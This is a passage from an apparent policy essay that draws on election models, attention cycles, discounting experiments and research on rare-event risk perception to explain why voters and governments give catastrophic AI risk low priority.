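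Wiener expects experts to worry more than the public about catastrophic risks that nobody alive has experienced, the reverse of the usual pattern for familiar dangers. AI does not fit this well. In the British survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, the public was more pessimistic than researchers about whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits, and in The Argument's American poll 27% of voters thought extinction likely. This may be because films have supplied the examples that history has not, as they did for the truck driver who brought up the *Terminator*. Wiener's argument better explains why AI risk gets low priority than why people would be unconcerned about it. It would be weaker if governments had spent steadily on other dangers that nobody alive had experienced. Wiener also warns that precautions can create catastrophic risks of their own, so neglect of a rare risk does not justify every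 measure against it.

### Elections in which waiting pays

Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, explain how a democracy could neglect prevention at home even if its voters were fully rational. In Hartmann's (2023) summary of their model, in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, voters can see what a government spends on prevention, whether a disaster happens, and what relief follows. They don't know whether a politician is corrupt, and they know less than politicians do about how likely the disaster was. Corrupt politicians can profit from prevention projects, so they will fund them even when voters don't need them.

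In a simplified version with invented numbers, a levee costs 10 and one politician in five is corrupt. In six terms out of ten the danger of flooding is high, and the levee prevents 20 of damage, for a net gain of 10. In the other four it prevents only 2, for a net loss of 8. Voters would gain an average of 6 per term from building levees only when the danger is high, and 2.8 from building one every term.

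Suppose at first that politicians don't care about re-election. Corrupt ones always build a levee, and honest ones build only when the danger is high. Of 100 incumbents, 20 corrupt and 48 honest ones build, and 32 honest ones don't. A voter who sees a new levee should therefore put the chance that the incumbent is corrupt at 20 in 68, or about 29%, compared with 20% for a challenger. So the voter should replace an incumbent who built and keep one who didn't.

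If politicians do want to keep their jobs, honest incumbents who know that the danger is high may still wait, because building a levee will lose them votes. As more honest incumbents wait, a levee becomes a stronger sign of corruption, and voters have more reason to punish anyone who builds one. Corrupt incumbents will wait too if they value office more than the money. In the end almost nobody builds, and voters re-elect most incumbents even though they know they are getting less protection than they need.

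Voters would be better off if they could credibly promise to re-elect every incumbent who builds a levee, but they would have no reason to keep the promise. By election day the levee is already built, and they are choosing whom to trust with the next term.

A flood could help an incumbent who built a levee, because it suggests the danger was high. *Learning about Voter Rationality* argues more generally that disasters change what voters can learn about an incumbent, so rational voters may change their votes after one without blaming anyone for the weather. But if the levee holds, voters may never find out how much damage it prevented.

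An experiment supports the idea that suspicion reduces spending on prevention. In *Who Do You Trust?*, players could contribute money to prevent a simulated disaster, and a leader who knew the true cost could exaggerate it. The researchers varied whether the leader profited when the others overpaid. Players trusted leaders who profited less and contributed less to prevention, according to UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?*. Unlike these players, who could see the leader's incentive, voters often have to guess at it.

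Hartmann found no sign of this suspicion among voters in southern Malawi, where floods come almost every year. In November 2018, 810 people from 36 villages each chose six times between two imaginary candidates for parliament. Working hard on a preparedness plan won a candidate less support than attending meetings to coordinate relief. But a plan that had limited the damage won about as much support as donating money to the village. This suggests that people value preparedness when it works but doubt that it will. A corruption conviction made no significant difference to how much support a candidate gained by preparing.

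This is weak evidence against Gailmard and Patty's model, because Hartmann told respondents which candidates were corrupt and that a flood had occurred. Voters in the model distrust prevention because they don't know such things.

The surveys by Gilens and colleagues are a more serious challenge. A large majority of Americans wanted more spending on disaster prevention, even if it meant higher taxes or less relief. People who distrust the government also favored this spending, although under the model they should be the most suspicious of it. Respondents rewarded hypothetical candidates more for prevention than for relief. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* also reports that the public is as interested in preparedness as in relief. Gilens and colleagues suspect that voters hear little about prevention and that officials underestimate its popularity. Actual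 votes seem to conflict with the surveys. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found that voters rewarded relief but not prevention.

Incumbents who cannot run again would be a good test. They have no votes to lose, so if this model is right, honest ones should spend more on prevention than incumbents who face another election. If they don't, fear of looking corrupt is probably not what holds back those who can run again.

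Some of the model's conditions hold for AI. Governments and companies know more about the danger than voters do, and some of them could profit from the remedies. A licensing rule, for example, could protect established companies from new competitors. Under the model, voters should therefore be most suspicious of safety measures whose advocates stand to gain. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported safety standards even if they slowed AI development. This is only weak evidence against the model, because the question specified independent standards, which removed much of the reason for suspicion. Asking the same question about standards written by the companies would be a better test.

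### Crowded agendas

Even an honest government with trusting voters can deal with only a few problems at a time. The economist Anthony Downs described how public interest in a problem rises and fades in a 1972 essay, *Up and Down with Ecology*, which the blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reproduces at length. At first, only a few experts or interest groups are alarmed by a bad situation. A dramatic event then brings it to the public's notice, and people are confident that the government can solve it. They gradually realize that solving it would be expensive and would take away things that many of them enjoy. Some get discouraged, some avoid thinking about it, others get bored, and a newer issue takes over. Afterward, the problem attracts attention only now and then, but the agencies and programs the government created for it usually survive.

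Downs thought that this cycle applies mainly to problems that hurt a minority, that result from arrangements benefiting a majority or a powerful minority, and that are not exciting in themselves, or no longer are. The second condition fits AI well, because the companies that build it and many of the people who use it gain from the rapid progress that creates the danger. The other two fit less well, because an AI catastrophe would hurt almost everybody and many people find AI exciting.

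If AI follows the cycle, a shocking event should push it to the top of public concern, and interest should then fall as people learn what they would lose if AI development slowed. Gallup's figures suggest the rise has not begun. The share naming technology as the country's main problem was still 1% in September 2026, despite warnings about rogue AI agents.

Downs relied on his own impressions, but Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested his idea with records of 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organization. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, and the peaks came during or just after the periods of greatest public concern. In the five areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. This supports Downs's claim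 that a burst of attention has lasting effects, although five areas is a small sample and reorganizing agencies is only a rough measure of attention. Peters and Hogwood also criticized the stages as vague because Downs did not make clear whether people discover the costs before or after the government acts. If they discover them before, the issue could fade before any agency is created.

Attention is just as scarce inside government. In *The Politics of Attention*, Jones and Baumgartner (2005) argue that American policymakers rarely lack information. Agencies, interest groups and think tanks send them far more than they can use, so most of their work is deciding what to ignore. Officials often overlook a change until it becomes severe or until someone with an interest in it campaigns about it. By then, policy is so far out of date that it needs a large correction.

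Suppose a danger grows by one unit a year and the government acts only when policy is five units behind. Policy stays the same for four years, then jumps by five units. If a war or recession takes up the agenda and raises the threshold to eight, policy changes three years later, by eight units. Rules that require supermajorities, or agreement between several institutions, add to the delay.

Governments can overreact too. Signals are usually ambiguous, and once an issue has attention, politicians and interest groups compete to say what it means. Jones and Baumgartner cite the US attack on Iraq over supposed weapons of mass destruction as an overreaction to vague evidence. Interpretations can also change quickly after years of neglect. In the 1950s Americans associated nuclear power with progress, but by the 1960s they associated it with environmental danger, unsafe workplaces and the spread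 of nuclear weapons. Both new facts and opponents' arguments contributed to this change.

For AI, this implies a long period with little legislation while warnings accumulate, then a burst of rules after an incident. Legislators might write those rules hastily and aim them at that incident, which may not resemble the worst danger. They would also respond more slowly if the incident came during a war or high inflation. David Balan, in a comment on an Econlib post (2008), guessed that prevention is politically rewarding after a disaster has happened, but saw a problem with threats big enough to endanger the whole earth.

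Jones and Baumgartner's account is hard to refute with a single case. The threshold for policy change depends on what else is happening and who is campaigning, so almost any delay is compatible with the account. A better test is to look across many policies, where frequent, moderate changes that kept pace with the evidence would count against it.

### Rational ignorance

Voters could push a neglected danger up the agenda by studying it and voting accordingly, but each has little to gain from the effort. This argument also goes back to Downs's 1957 economic theory of democracy. Chirat and Hédoin (2023), in *Toward an economic theory of populism*, emphasize uncertainty in that theory. A voter who is unsure which candidate is better must spend time to find out, and one vote will almost certainly not change the result.

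Suppose one of two candidates would carry out a program that cuts every American's chance of dying in a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. If a life is valued at $13 million, the program is worth $13,000 to each voter. But if a single vote has a 1-in-10-million chance of deciding the election, finding out which candidate supports the program is worth only about a tenth of a cent to each voter. *The Politics Of Disaster* (Appel 2011) quotes the legal scholar Ilya Somin, who argues that such "rationally ignorant" voters give politicians too little reason to prepare for very rare but devastating disasters, such as Hurricane Katrina.

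The calculation changes if voters care about other people. The program is worth $4.3 trillion to the country, and a 1-in-10-million chance of securing it is worth $430,000. Someone who values a stranger's life at only 1% of their own should still value the information at about $4,300, enough to justify a good deal of reading. So ignorance is rational only for voters who are almost entirely selfish or who see little difference between the candidates. Voters may well see little difference between candidates on AI, as the AP-NORC poll suggested.

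Ignorance also does not explain why people would underrate a danger, since someone who has never studied a risk could as easily overrate it. In the Econlib post that Balan was answering, the economist Bryan Caplan instead blamed neglected prevention on voters' irrationality.

The Argument's poll is even harder to reconcile with the model. Voters who already think AI is likely to cause human extinction don't need to study the subject to learn that it is dangerous, yet they were hardly more likely than others to make it a priority. Rational ignorance might explain why they know little about which policies would help, but not why they rank the issue so low.

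The model is more useful for explaining who influences the details of a law. Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI companies $10 billion each and reduce risk by the same 0.1 points. The total benefit would be more than 80 times the total cost. Each company has good reason to pay lawyers and lobbyists to study every clause, while a citizen who would gain $13,000 has almost no reason to read the rule. *The Political Economy of Attention* (2024) adds that sensational news may crowd out political information, giving governments more freedom to act against their constituents' interests. If this is right, AI companies should have the most influence over technical provisions that get no news coverage, and less over questions the public follows, such as where to build data centers. It would be evidence against this if legislatures regularly imposed costly technical rules on the companies without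 public pressure.

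## Experiments on delay: how much people discount future harm

People who understand a danger may still neglect it because the harm lies years ahead. This tendency, called temporal discounting, could explain AI's low priority if people discount future harm steeply enough and expect an AI catastrophe to be far enough away. Researchers have measured how steeply people discount by asking them to choose between benefits that arrive at different dates. They have also studied why people prefer the earlier benefit, since impatience is only one possible reason.

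### Two formulas

The discount factor in the cost-benefit formula, 1 / (1 + d)^t, gives the weight of a harm t years away. Because the rate d is constant, each extra year of delay removes the same percentage of the remaining weight. This is exponential discounting, and economists usually assume that people discount this way in their own choices. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed the model in 1937 but did not claim that people behave this way. According to *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002), he called the assumption "completely arbitrary", and economists adopted the model largely because it was simple and resembled compound interest.

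In experiments, people tend to apply a high yearly rate to short delays and a lower one to long delays. A hyperbolic formula describes this pattern:

weight = 1 / (1 + kt)

The constant k is the discount rate for the first year, and the rate falls as the delay grows. If k is 0.2, the rate is 20% for the first year but about 3% for the twenty-sixth.

Someone who discounts hyperbolically can approve a plan and then refuse to carry it out. Suppose a safety program costs $100 billion and prevents $150 billion of damage five years later. With k at 0.2, the damage counts as only $75 billion today, so the person rejects a program that starts now. If the program starts in ten years, the cost counts as $33 billion and the damage as $37.5 billion, so the person approves it. But when the ten years are up, the person faces the original choice and again refuses to pay. Voters like this could support future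 prevention indefinitely without ever agreeing to pay for it. An exponential discounter would not change their mind, because for them postponing the program shrinks the cost and the benefit by the same proportion.

Neither formula explains why people discount. Someone may give little weight to a benefit promised for 2050 because they are impatient, because they doubt it will arrive, or because they expect people in 2050 to need it less. Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" to cover all these reasons and "time preference" only for wanting satisfaction sooner. They found that estimates of the discount rate varied enormously, even within single studies. They blamed this partly on differences in how researchers asked the question and partly on the assumption that one number could represent several motives.

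### Lives now or lives later

The best-known estimates of how much people discount future lives come from *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (Cropper, Aydede and Portney, 1994), which used a telephone survey of about 3,000 American households in 1990 and 1991. Interviewers described two pollution programs of equal cost and said there was money for only one. In a typical version, Program A would save 100 lives now and Program B would save 200 lives in 25 years. Of those who heard this version, 68% chose Program A, according to a 1992 article by Cropper and Portney for the research institute Resources for the Future. Interviewers then changed the number of lives Program B would save and asked again, which made it possible to estimate how many future lives the median respondent considered equal to one life today.

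Respondents judged saving one life now equal to saving 6 lives in 25 years or 45 lives in 100 years. With exponential discounting at a yearly rate d, 6 = (1 + d)^25 gives d of about 7.4%, and 45 = (1 + d)^100 gives about 3.9%. The published figure for 100 years is 3.8% because Cropper and colleagues compound continuously.

The table gives their medians for all five delays. Its last two columns show how many future lives would equal one life today under a constant discount rate of 7.4% and under the hyperbolic formula with k = 0.2.

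| Delay | Future lives equal to one life today | Published yearly rate | Exponential, 7.4% | Hyperbolic, k = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.3 | 16.8% | 1.4 | 2 |
| 10 years | 3 | 11.2% | 2 | 3 |
| 25 years | 6 | 7.4% | 6 | 6 |
| 50 years | 11 | 4.8% | 36 | 11 |
| 100 years | 45 | 3.8% | about 1,300 | 21 |

The constant rate understates how much people discount over five years and greatly overstates it over a century. The hyperbolic formula fits well up to 50 years, but at 100 years it gives less than half the observed number. Different people answered for different delays, which could have distorted the pattern. But the rate also fell between 5 and 10 years in the national sample and between 25 and 100 years in the Maryland sample, so the fall is probably real.

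Responses varied widely around the medians. About 10% of respondents preferred the later program even when it saved fewer lives, often because they felt responsible for future generations. By contrast, 38% would rather save 100 people now than 4,000 in 25 years, and 47% would rather save 100 now than 7,000 in a century.

These choices concerned strangers, but an AI catastrophe would threaten the respondents too. People seem to discount their own future health somewhat less than other people's. *Estimating time preferences for health using discrete choice experiments* (van der Pol and Cairns, 2001) found median rates between 5.5% and 9.1% a year for people's own health, and between 7.8% and 14.7% for the health of others, in a British postal survey.

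### What respondents had in mind

Many people who always chose to save lives now did not seem to think that future lives were worth less. In the Washington area survey, where the delays were mostly 25 and 50 years, 31% of them said that technology would provide ways to save people in the future. They doubted that the later deaths would happen, or thought that later generations could prevent them more easily. Cropper and colleagues conceded that such people may not have been answering the intended question. Another 15% said that the future is uncertain, and 32% gave the reason closest to impatience, that one should live day by day.

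A later experiment gave 401 respondents different versions of the choice between present and future lives, some of which brought considerations such as uncertainty to mind. Discount rates varied widely between versions, and many versions produced no preference for present over future generations. The ratio of 45 to 1 is therefore better read as the answer to one particular question than as a general measure of how much people value lives in the next century.

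*Do people favour policies that protect future generations* (Graham, Bland and colleagues, 2017) found even less sign of discounting among nearly 10,000 people in Britain. Respondents chose between three policies that gave different amounts of benefit to their own generation, their children's and their grandchildren's. One set of policies saved lives and another protected homes and businesses against severe floods. In both cases only a minority chose the policy that was best for their own generation.

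The flood result is weak evidence that people discount environmental harm less than financial loss, because Graham and colleagues did not ask the same people about money. Cropper and colleagues asked people in their national survey about both saving lives and money, with the money question offering a choice between $10,000 now and a larger lottery prize in five or ten years. The median discount rate over five years was 20% for money, close to the 16.8% for lives. People who wanted the money now also tended to want to save lives now. The lives were those of pollution victims, so these results count against a large difference in how people discount environmental and financial outcomes.

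Choices about money are also hard to interpret. People can save or borrow, so they don't have to spend a payment on the day it arrives. A patient person with an overdue bill may take the $10,000 now, and an impatient person with cheap credit may borrow now and wait for the larger prize. High discount rates for money may therefore reflect people's finances more than indifference to the future.

### Whether people doubt the benefits or dislike the wait

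Choices about government policy raise a further problem, because politicians have to keep their promises for years before anyone benefits. In *Does Timing Matter?* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2008), 1,067 Americans read a short briefing about Social Security, the federal pension program. It explained that the program was heading for financial trouble, which would bring large tax increases and benefit cuts unless a smaller tax increase and benefit cut were made now. Participants were randomly assigned to read that the trouble was 5, 10 or 40 years away.

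Support for the reform, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.10 lower when the trouble was 40 years away than when it was 5 years away. This is a moderate effect, about as large as the difference between people with and without a college degree. This difference may understate the effect of a 40-year delay, because people who read that the trouble was 40 years away gave a median answer of 20 years when asked afterwards how far away it was.

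The delay mattered mainly to people who distrusted the government with money. Moving the benefits from 5 to 40 years away lowered willingness to pay by 18 points out of 100 among those who thought the government wasted a lot of tax revenue, but had no detectable effect among everyone else. Impatience alone should have lowered willingness to pay in both groups.

This result has two weaknesses. Jacobs and Matthews found a clear difference between the groups on only one of their three measures of support, and it was largest among respondents they had not told that experts expected the reform to work. Searching through subsets like this makes it easier to mistake chance for a real pattern. They also could not assign people to trust the government, and those who do may differ in other ways. Jacobs and Matthews (2012), in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?*, added a second round of interviews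 and again concluded that discounting came largely from uncertainty about whether the policy would have the promised effect and whether politicians would stick to it. They found little evidence of impatience.

Their later experiments avoided the second weakness by randomly varying who would run a policy. In *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2017), respondents considered a rise in the gasoline tax to repair roads and bridges. Support was a third higher when local governments or the Army Corps of Engineers would manage the work than when Congress would, according to the summary *Why citizens don't like paying for public goods*. Among conservatives, support was twice as high with local governments in charge as with Congress. The difference came from people's confidence that the institution would keep its promise.

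People were also more willing to pay when the tax went into a separate fund that the government could use only for the stated purpose. But handing budget decisions to unelected, nonpartisan officials did little to reassure them. The Army Corps is also unelected, so people may trust particular institutions that they know without trusting expert bodies in general. These experiments show that doubt makes people less willing to invest in the future, but not how much of the effect of delay comes from doubt, because the researchers varied the institution and the rules and did not vary the date.

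### Why studies of trust disagree

In February 2019, researchers in Finland showed 830 adults seven pairs of imaginary policies and asked which policy in each pair they preferred. In this conjoint experiment, the researchers varied several features of each policy at random to estimate how much each feature affected people's choices. Policies that would bring benefits in 5 to 10 years were as popular as those that would bring them within two years. A delay of 20 to 30 years lowered the chance that people would choose a policy by 3.7 percentage points, compared with about 19 points for a large tax increase.

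In *Policy Discounting Across and Beyond the Lifespan* (2023), Matthew Barnfield, a political scientist in London, reported using the same method with 2,405 people in Britain that year. The policies they considered would save between 500 and 100,000 lives at the government's immediate expense. Support declined steadily as the benefits moved further into the future, without the sharp drop Barnfield had expected once they fell beyond the respondent's own lifetime. Among people without children, the chance of choosing a policy was about 57% if it paid off within their lifetime, 49% if shortly afterwards and 41% if long afterwards. Parents' answers were only about two points higher, according to the study's *Supplementary Material*. The number of lives saved mattered much more than the delay, and people preferred larger benefits later to smaller ones sooner.

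The Finnish researchers found no sign that trust made people more patient, since the penalty for a long delay was about the same whether or not people trusted parliament, politicians and parties. But in *Governing for Future Generations*, Fairbrother, Arrhenius and colleagues (2021) concluded that trust matters a great deal. They surveyed about 4,700 people in Sweden, Spain, South Korea and China about policies to reduce global warming or the national debt, which would cost people today and benefit later generations. In all four countries, trust in the national parliament predicted support better than concern for future generations did.

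These results could both be correct, because the researchers measured different things. The Finnish team tested whether trust reduces the penalty for delay. Every policy that Fairbrother and colleagues described was long-term, so they could test only whether trusting people support such policies more. Trust could raise support for a policy by the same amount whether its benefits arrive in 2 years or in 30.

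The Finnish respondents also had less need to trust politicians. Each description stated how likely the policy was to work and how much it would improve people's lives, and respondents preferred the policies that were more likely to work. Someone told that a benefit is very likely does not have to judge whether politicians will deliver it. Fairbrother and colleagues gave no such assurance. In a randomized experiment within their survey, some people considered an actual reduction in warming or debt, and others considered only a government announcement of policies to achieve one. People expected less benefit from the announcement, except in China. Fairbrother and colleagues think the British respondents in the survey by Graham and colleagues were so generous to future generations because the benefits in that survey were never in doubt.

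The type of trust may matter as well. In the Social Security experiment, the effect of delay varied with answers to the question about wasting money, but not with a general measure of trust in government. Trust made no difference in Finland either, but only 87 of the Finnish respondents had high political trust, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

The strong link with trust in the four-country surveys is only a correlation. Fairbrother and colleagues did not measure party preference, and people whose own party is in power may both trust parliament more and be more willing to pay for its policies. One result does suggest that confidence matters more than calculations about the future. Respondents who expected living standards to rise were more willing to make sacrifices for future generations, perhaps because they were also more confident that the sacrifices would work. Economists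 often justify discounting by arguing that later generations will be richer and so need less help, which would predict the opposite.

### Whether delay explains AI's low priority

Cropper and colleagues found much steeper discounting over short delays than over 25 years. At the ratio of 2.3 lives to 1, a harm five years away keeps only 43% of its weight, and at 3 to 1, a harm ten years away keeps 33%. Applying the 25-year rate of 7.4% would instead give 70% (1 / 1.074^5) at five years and 49% at ten. The lower figures are better estimates for these delays because they come from questions about them.

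A large risk remains large even at the lower figures. The program that would cut the chance of all Americans being killed from 1% to 0.9% is worth $4.3 trillion if the danger is immediate. The median respondent's discounting would reduce this to about $1.9 trillion for a danger five years away and about $1.4 trillion for one ten years away. Impatience alone would shrink a harm to 1% of its weight only if people discounted it at about 150% a year for a harm five years away, or 58% a year for one ten years away.

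Some people do discount this steeply. In the national survey, 28% of respondents gave lives ten years away at most about 2% of the weight of lives today. But in The Argument's poll, about 93% of the voters who expected AI to cause human extinction left AI out of their top two issues. Even if all the heaviest discounters were in that 93%, steep discounting would not explain why most of the group left AI out.

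Discounting matters more for people who think the danger is decades away, as many seemed to in the 2023 poll by Rethink Priorities. Over 50 years, the ratio of 11 lives to 1 reduces the program's value to about $390 billion, which is still more than 1% of a year's US output. A voter who thinks extinction is likely also has a much higher probability in mind than 1%. A 50% chance of extinction in 50 years, discounted at 11 to 1, carries the same weight as a 4.5% chance today.

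Doubt about whether prevention will work could reduce its value much further. Suppose a voter gives a catastrophe ten years away a third of its full weight and thinks a government program has only a 10% chance of working as promised. The program is then worth about 3% of its full value to that voter, and most of the reduction comes from doubt. In the cost-benefit formula, this doubt lowers the share of the risk that the program removes, so a voter could care a great deal about the future and still see little point in paying.

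None of these experiments was about AI, so it is uncertain whether such doubt is common in that area. Widespread doubt would fit the AP-NORC finding that few Americans think either party has an advantage in handling AI. Voters who feel this way may already believe the danger is close, and hearing so again would give them no reason to think a safety program would work.

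## Experiments on small probabilities and very large losses

People might also neglect an AI catastrophe because they think it is improbable, or because they cannot grasp how many people it would kill. The first explanation is puzzling because, in the best-known theory of risky choice, people give small probabilities too much weight.

### The weight people give to a stated chance

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman developed prospect theory to describe how people choose between gambles. In this theory, a person turns each stated chance p into a decision weight w(p). For losses, Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, used this formula:

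w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

Tversky and Kahneman (1992) modeled the weight people give to a chance p of a loss as p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ). If δ were 1, the weight would equal the chance. They estimated δ at 0.69, which means people treat a 1% chance of a loss roughly as if it were 4%. People underweight large chances, treating 50% as about 45% and 90% as about 77%.

Someone who followed this formula would overpay for protection against AI. They would treat a cut in the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.9% as a cut of about 0.27 percentage points, nearly three times its actual size.

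The estimate comes from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who chose between gambles and sure amounts of money. The median student considered a 1% chance of losing $400 as bad as losing $14 for certain, although the gamble's average loss is $4. When the chance of a loss was 10% or less, students considered the gamble worse than losing its average loss for certain about 80% of the time.

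The formula is less reliable for a risk like extinction. Tversky and Kahneman report a reasonably good fit for chances between 5% and 95%, which excludes 1%. The students' answers at 1% were erratic. They valued a 1% chance of losing $400 at 3.5 times its average loss, but a 1% chance of losing $200 at only 1.5 times. The students also did not win or lose money on their choices, and Tversky and Kahneman expected the pattern only when outcomes were not extreme.

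### Odds people read and odds they experience

People usually have to judge everyday dangers from what has happened to them and to others they know, rather than from stated odds. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) studied 100 students at the Technion in Israel to test whether this difference affects choices. Half read descriptions of gambles. The other half saw two unlabeled buttons, and each click showed one outcome drawn at random from that button's gamble. They could click as often as they liked before choosing a button to play for real money, at two cents a point.

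One problem offered a choice between a sure loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of the students who read the odds, 64% took the sure loss, compared with only 28% of those who learned by clicking. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction that underweighting rare events would produce.

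The median student clicked 15 times in total, and 78% of the students saw the rare outcome less often than its true odds implied. Small samples make this likely. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% chance of a loss, they will see two losses on average, but about 392 of them will see one or none. In a place with a 1% yearly chance of a flood, about 74% of people who live there for 30 years will never see one.

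Later studies confirmed the gap but found it was smaller. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) reports an average gap of 13.3 points for chances of 5% or less, and 18.7 points when people chose between a risky option and a safe one. It also notes that North Korea carried out 147 missile tests between 1984 and March 2020, and that a visitor to Seoul described a hotel breakfast carrying on as usual after one of them. Yet South Korea responded to Covid-19 faster than most countries, probably because an outbreak of a related virus had caused panic there in 2015.

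Researchers disagree about what explains the gap. Fox and Hadar (2006), in *“Decisions from experience” = sampling error + prospect theory*, reanalyzed the data of Hertwig and colleagues using the odds that each student had actually seen. Most choices then fitted prospect theory. In their own version with 46 students, people's estimates of the odds had a correlation of 0.97 with what they had seen. On this view, people neglect rare events because they happen to have seen too few of them, and don't underweight the ones they know about. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that sampling error doesn't fully explain the underweighting.

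If Fox and Hadar are right, a warning that gives people accurate odds should correct the neglect. But if Barron and Ursino are right, people who have gone a long time without a disaster may still underweight the danger after learning the odds.

People learn about AI from both descriptions and experience. They can learn about its most extreme danger, human extinction, only from descriptions such as expert warnings and films, because nobody has experienced it. But people who use AI every day have many harmless experiences with it. Annenberg's finding that heavy users were less negative about AI than others fits this account, although people who like AI are also more likely to become heavy users.

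Describing an event can also make it seem more likely. Hertwig and Wulff cite research that found this effect when people were asked to imagine an event, such as committing a robbery and getting arrested. Asking people in a poll whether AI could end humanity may have a similar effect.

### Chances too small to worry about

Insurance is a good test of whether people overweight small chances outside a laboratory. If homeowners treated a 1% chance of a $100,000 flood as 4%, many would pay more than $1,000 a year, the average loss, to insure against it. But few Americans in flood zones bought flood insurance in the 1970s, even after the federal government heavily subsidized it. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) cites a federal estimate that only 17% of the residents most affected by Hurricane Harvey had flood insurance.

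*Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977), by the psychologist Paul Slovic and four colleagues, reports laboratory experiments in which participants bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. Economists would expect the reverse from people who dislike risk. One explanation the researchers considered is that people won't protect themselves against a loss whose probability falls below some threshold, in effect treating the chance as zero.

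In a later review, *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985) defend this habit as understandable, because people have a "finite reservoir of concern" and anyone who worried about every remote danger could not get on with life. Surveys of homeowners also counted against the simpler explanation that people expect the government to rescue them. Most said they expected no federal aid after a disaster, and they seemed not to have thought about how they would recover.

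Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, give an economic explanation for the threshold. Finding out the true probability of a rare event takes time and effort. People who suspect the probability is very small may reasonably not bother, and so never learn that the insurance is a bargain.

*Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* reports an insurance experiment in which people faced very small chances of losing large sums of money. Many would pay nothing, while many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the researchers left the odds vague, fewer people refused to pay, and those willing to pay offered more.

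This split could reconcile the insurance findings with prospect theory if people either dismiss a small chance or, once they take it seriously, give it too much weight. In that case, almost nobody would give it close to the average weight.

AI resembles the experiment with vague odds, because experts disagree widely about the probability of a catastrophe. That should lead fewer people to dismiss the danger. But the disagreement also makes it very hard for an ordinary person to find out the true odds, and Kunreuther and Pauly expect people to ignore a risk when that is the case.

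AI risk could also fall below the threshold when people consider it over a short period. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that the median American put the chance of extinction from any cause in the next 100 years at 5%. Spread evenly, that is about one chance in 2,000 each year, a twentieth of the yearly flood risk that many homeowners ignore. Governments that budget annually may consider the yearly figure rather than the 5%.

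In areas other than AI, people tend to take a small risk more seriously when it is stated over a longer period. A 1% yearly chance of a flood becomes a 22% chance of at least one flood in 25 years. Slovic and colleagues found that people were more favorable to seat belts when they considered a lifetime of driving, with a 1% chance of death, than a single trip, with a chance of about 1 in 3.5 million. In six high-stakes experiments by Chaudhry and colleagues, people who saw the cumulative chance of loss over many years were more likely to pay for protection, and this held even when they decided repeatedly and learned each time whether a loss had occurred. Very long periods made people less sensitive to the size of the chance, so a figure for a century might work less well than one for a decade or two.

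People may also undervalue AI safety because it reduces the danger without eliminating it. Slovic and colleagues asked students whether they would get vaccinated against a disease that would infect 20% of the population. When the vaccine protected half of the people who received it, 40% said yes. When it gave complete protection against one of two equally common strains and none against the other, 57% said yes. Both vaccines cut a person's risk from 20% to 10%, but more students accepted the one that eliminated the risk from one strain. Nobody can promise that AI safety work will eliminate any part of the risk from AI.

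A probability threshold can explain why people who think a catastrophe is very unlikely give AI low priority. But in The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, and most of them still left AI out of their top two issues. A threshold cannot explain their choice, because the probability they assign is far above any plausible threshold.

### Whether more deaths seem worse

Under the cost-benefit standard, a small chance matters if the loss is big enough. The standard works only if people's concern grows with the number of deaths. Wiener argued that concern does not keep pace with the death toll, and The Arithmetic of Compassion's *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?* (2019) discusses this tendency as "psychic numbing". Slovic and colleagues similarly observed in 1985 that people are no more moved by a plane crash that kills 500 than by one that kills 300.

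Numbing could explain neglect of extinction risk only if concern almost stopped growing as the number of deaths rose. Tversky and Kahneman also estimated that the pain of a monetary loss grows in proportion to the loss raised to the power 0.88. If the same were true of deaths, the death of 8 billion people would feel about 2,700 times as bad as the death of a million, instead of 8,000 times. That threefold difference is small next to the disagreement among experts about the probability of extinction.

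Coleman and colleagues came close to testing this in January 2023 with 1,000 Americans. They asked how likely human extinction this century would have to be before reducing the risk should become the very highest priority of governments and society. The median answer was 20%. Among the half of participants who first answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, the median answer for extinction was 9.5%.

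Comparing the two disasters therefore made people more sensitive to scale, but their concern was still far from proportional to deaths. If it were proportional, someone who thinks the certain death of a million people should be society's top priority would say the same of a 1 in 8,000 (0.0125%) chance of extinction, which would kill about 8,000 times as many. The 9.5% that people gave after thinking about the city is 760 times higher. Part of the difference may reflect doubts about whether anyone can prevent extinction, or a reluctance to put any one problem above all others.

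People respond to numbers more readily when they can compare them directly. That may be why the number of lives saved mattered so much in Barnfield's British experiment, where respondents chose between policies that each stated how many lives they would save. In the plane crash example, people react to one disaster at a time. Voters usually consider AI on its own too, because nobody gives them a list of dangers and death tolls to compare.

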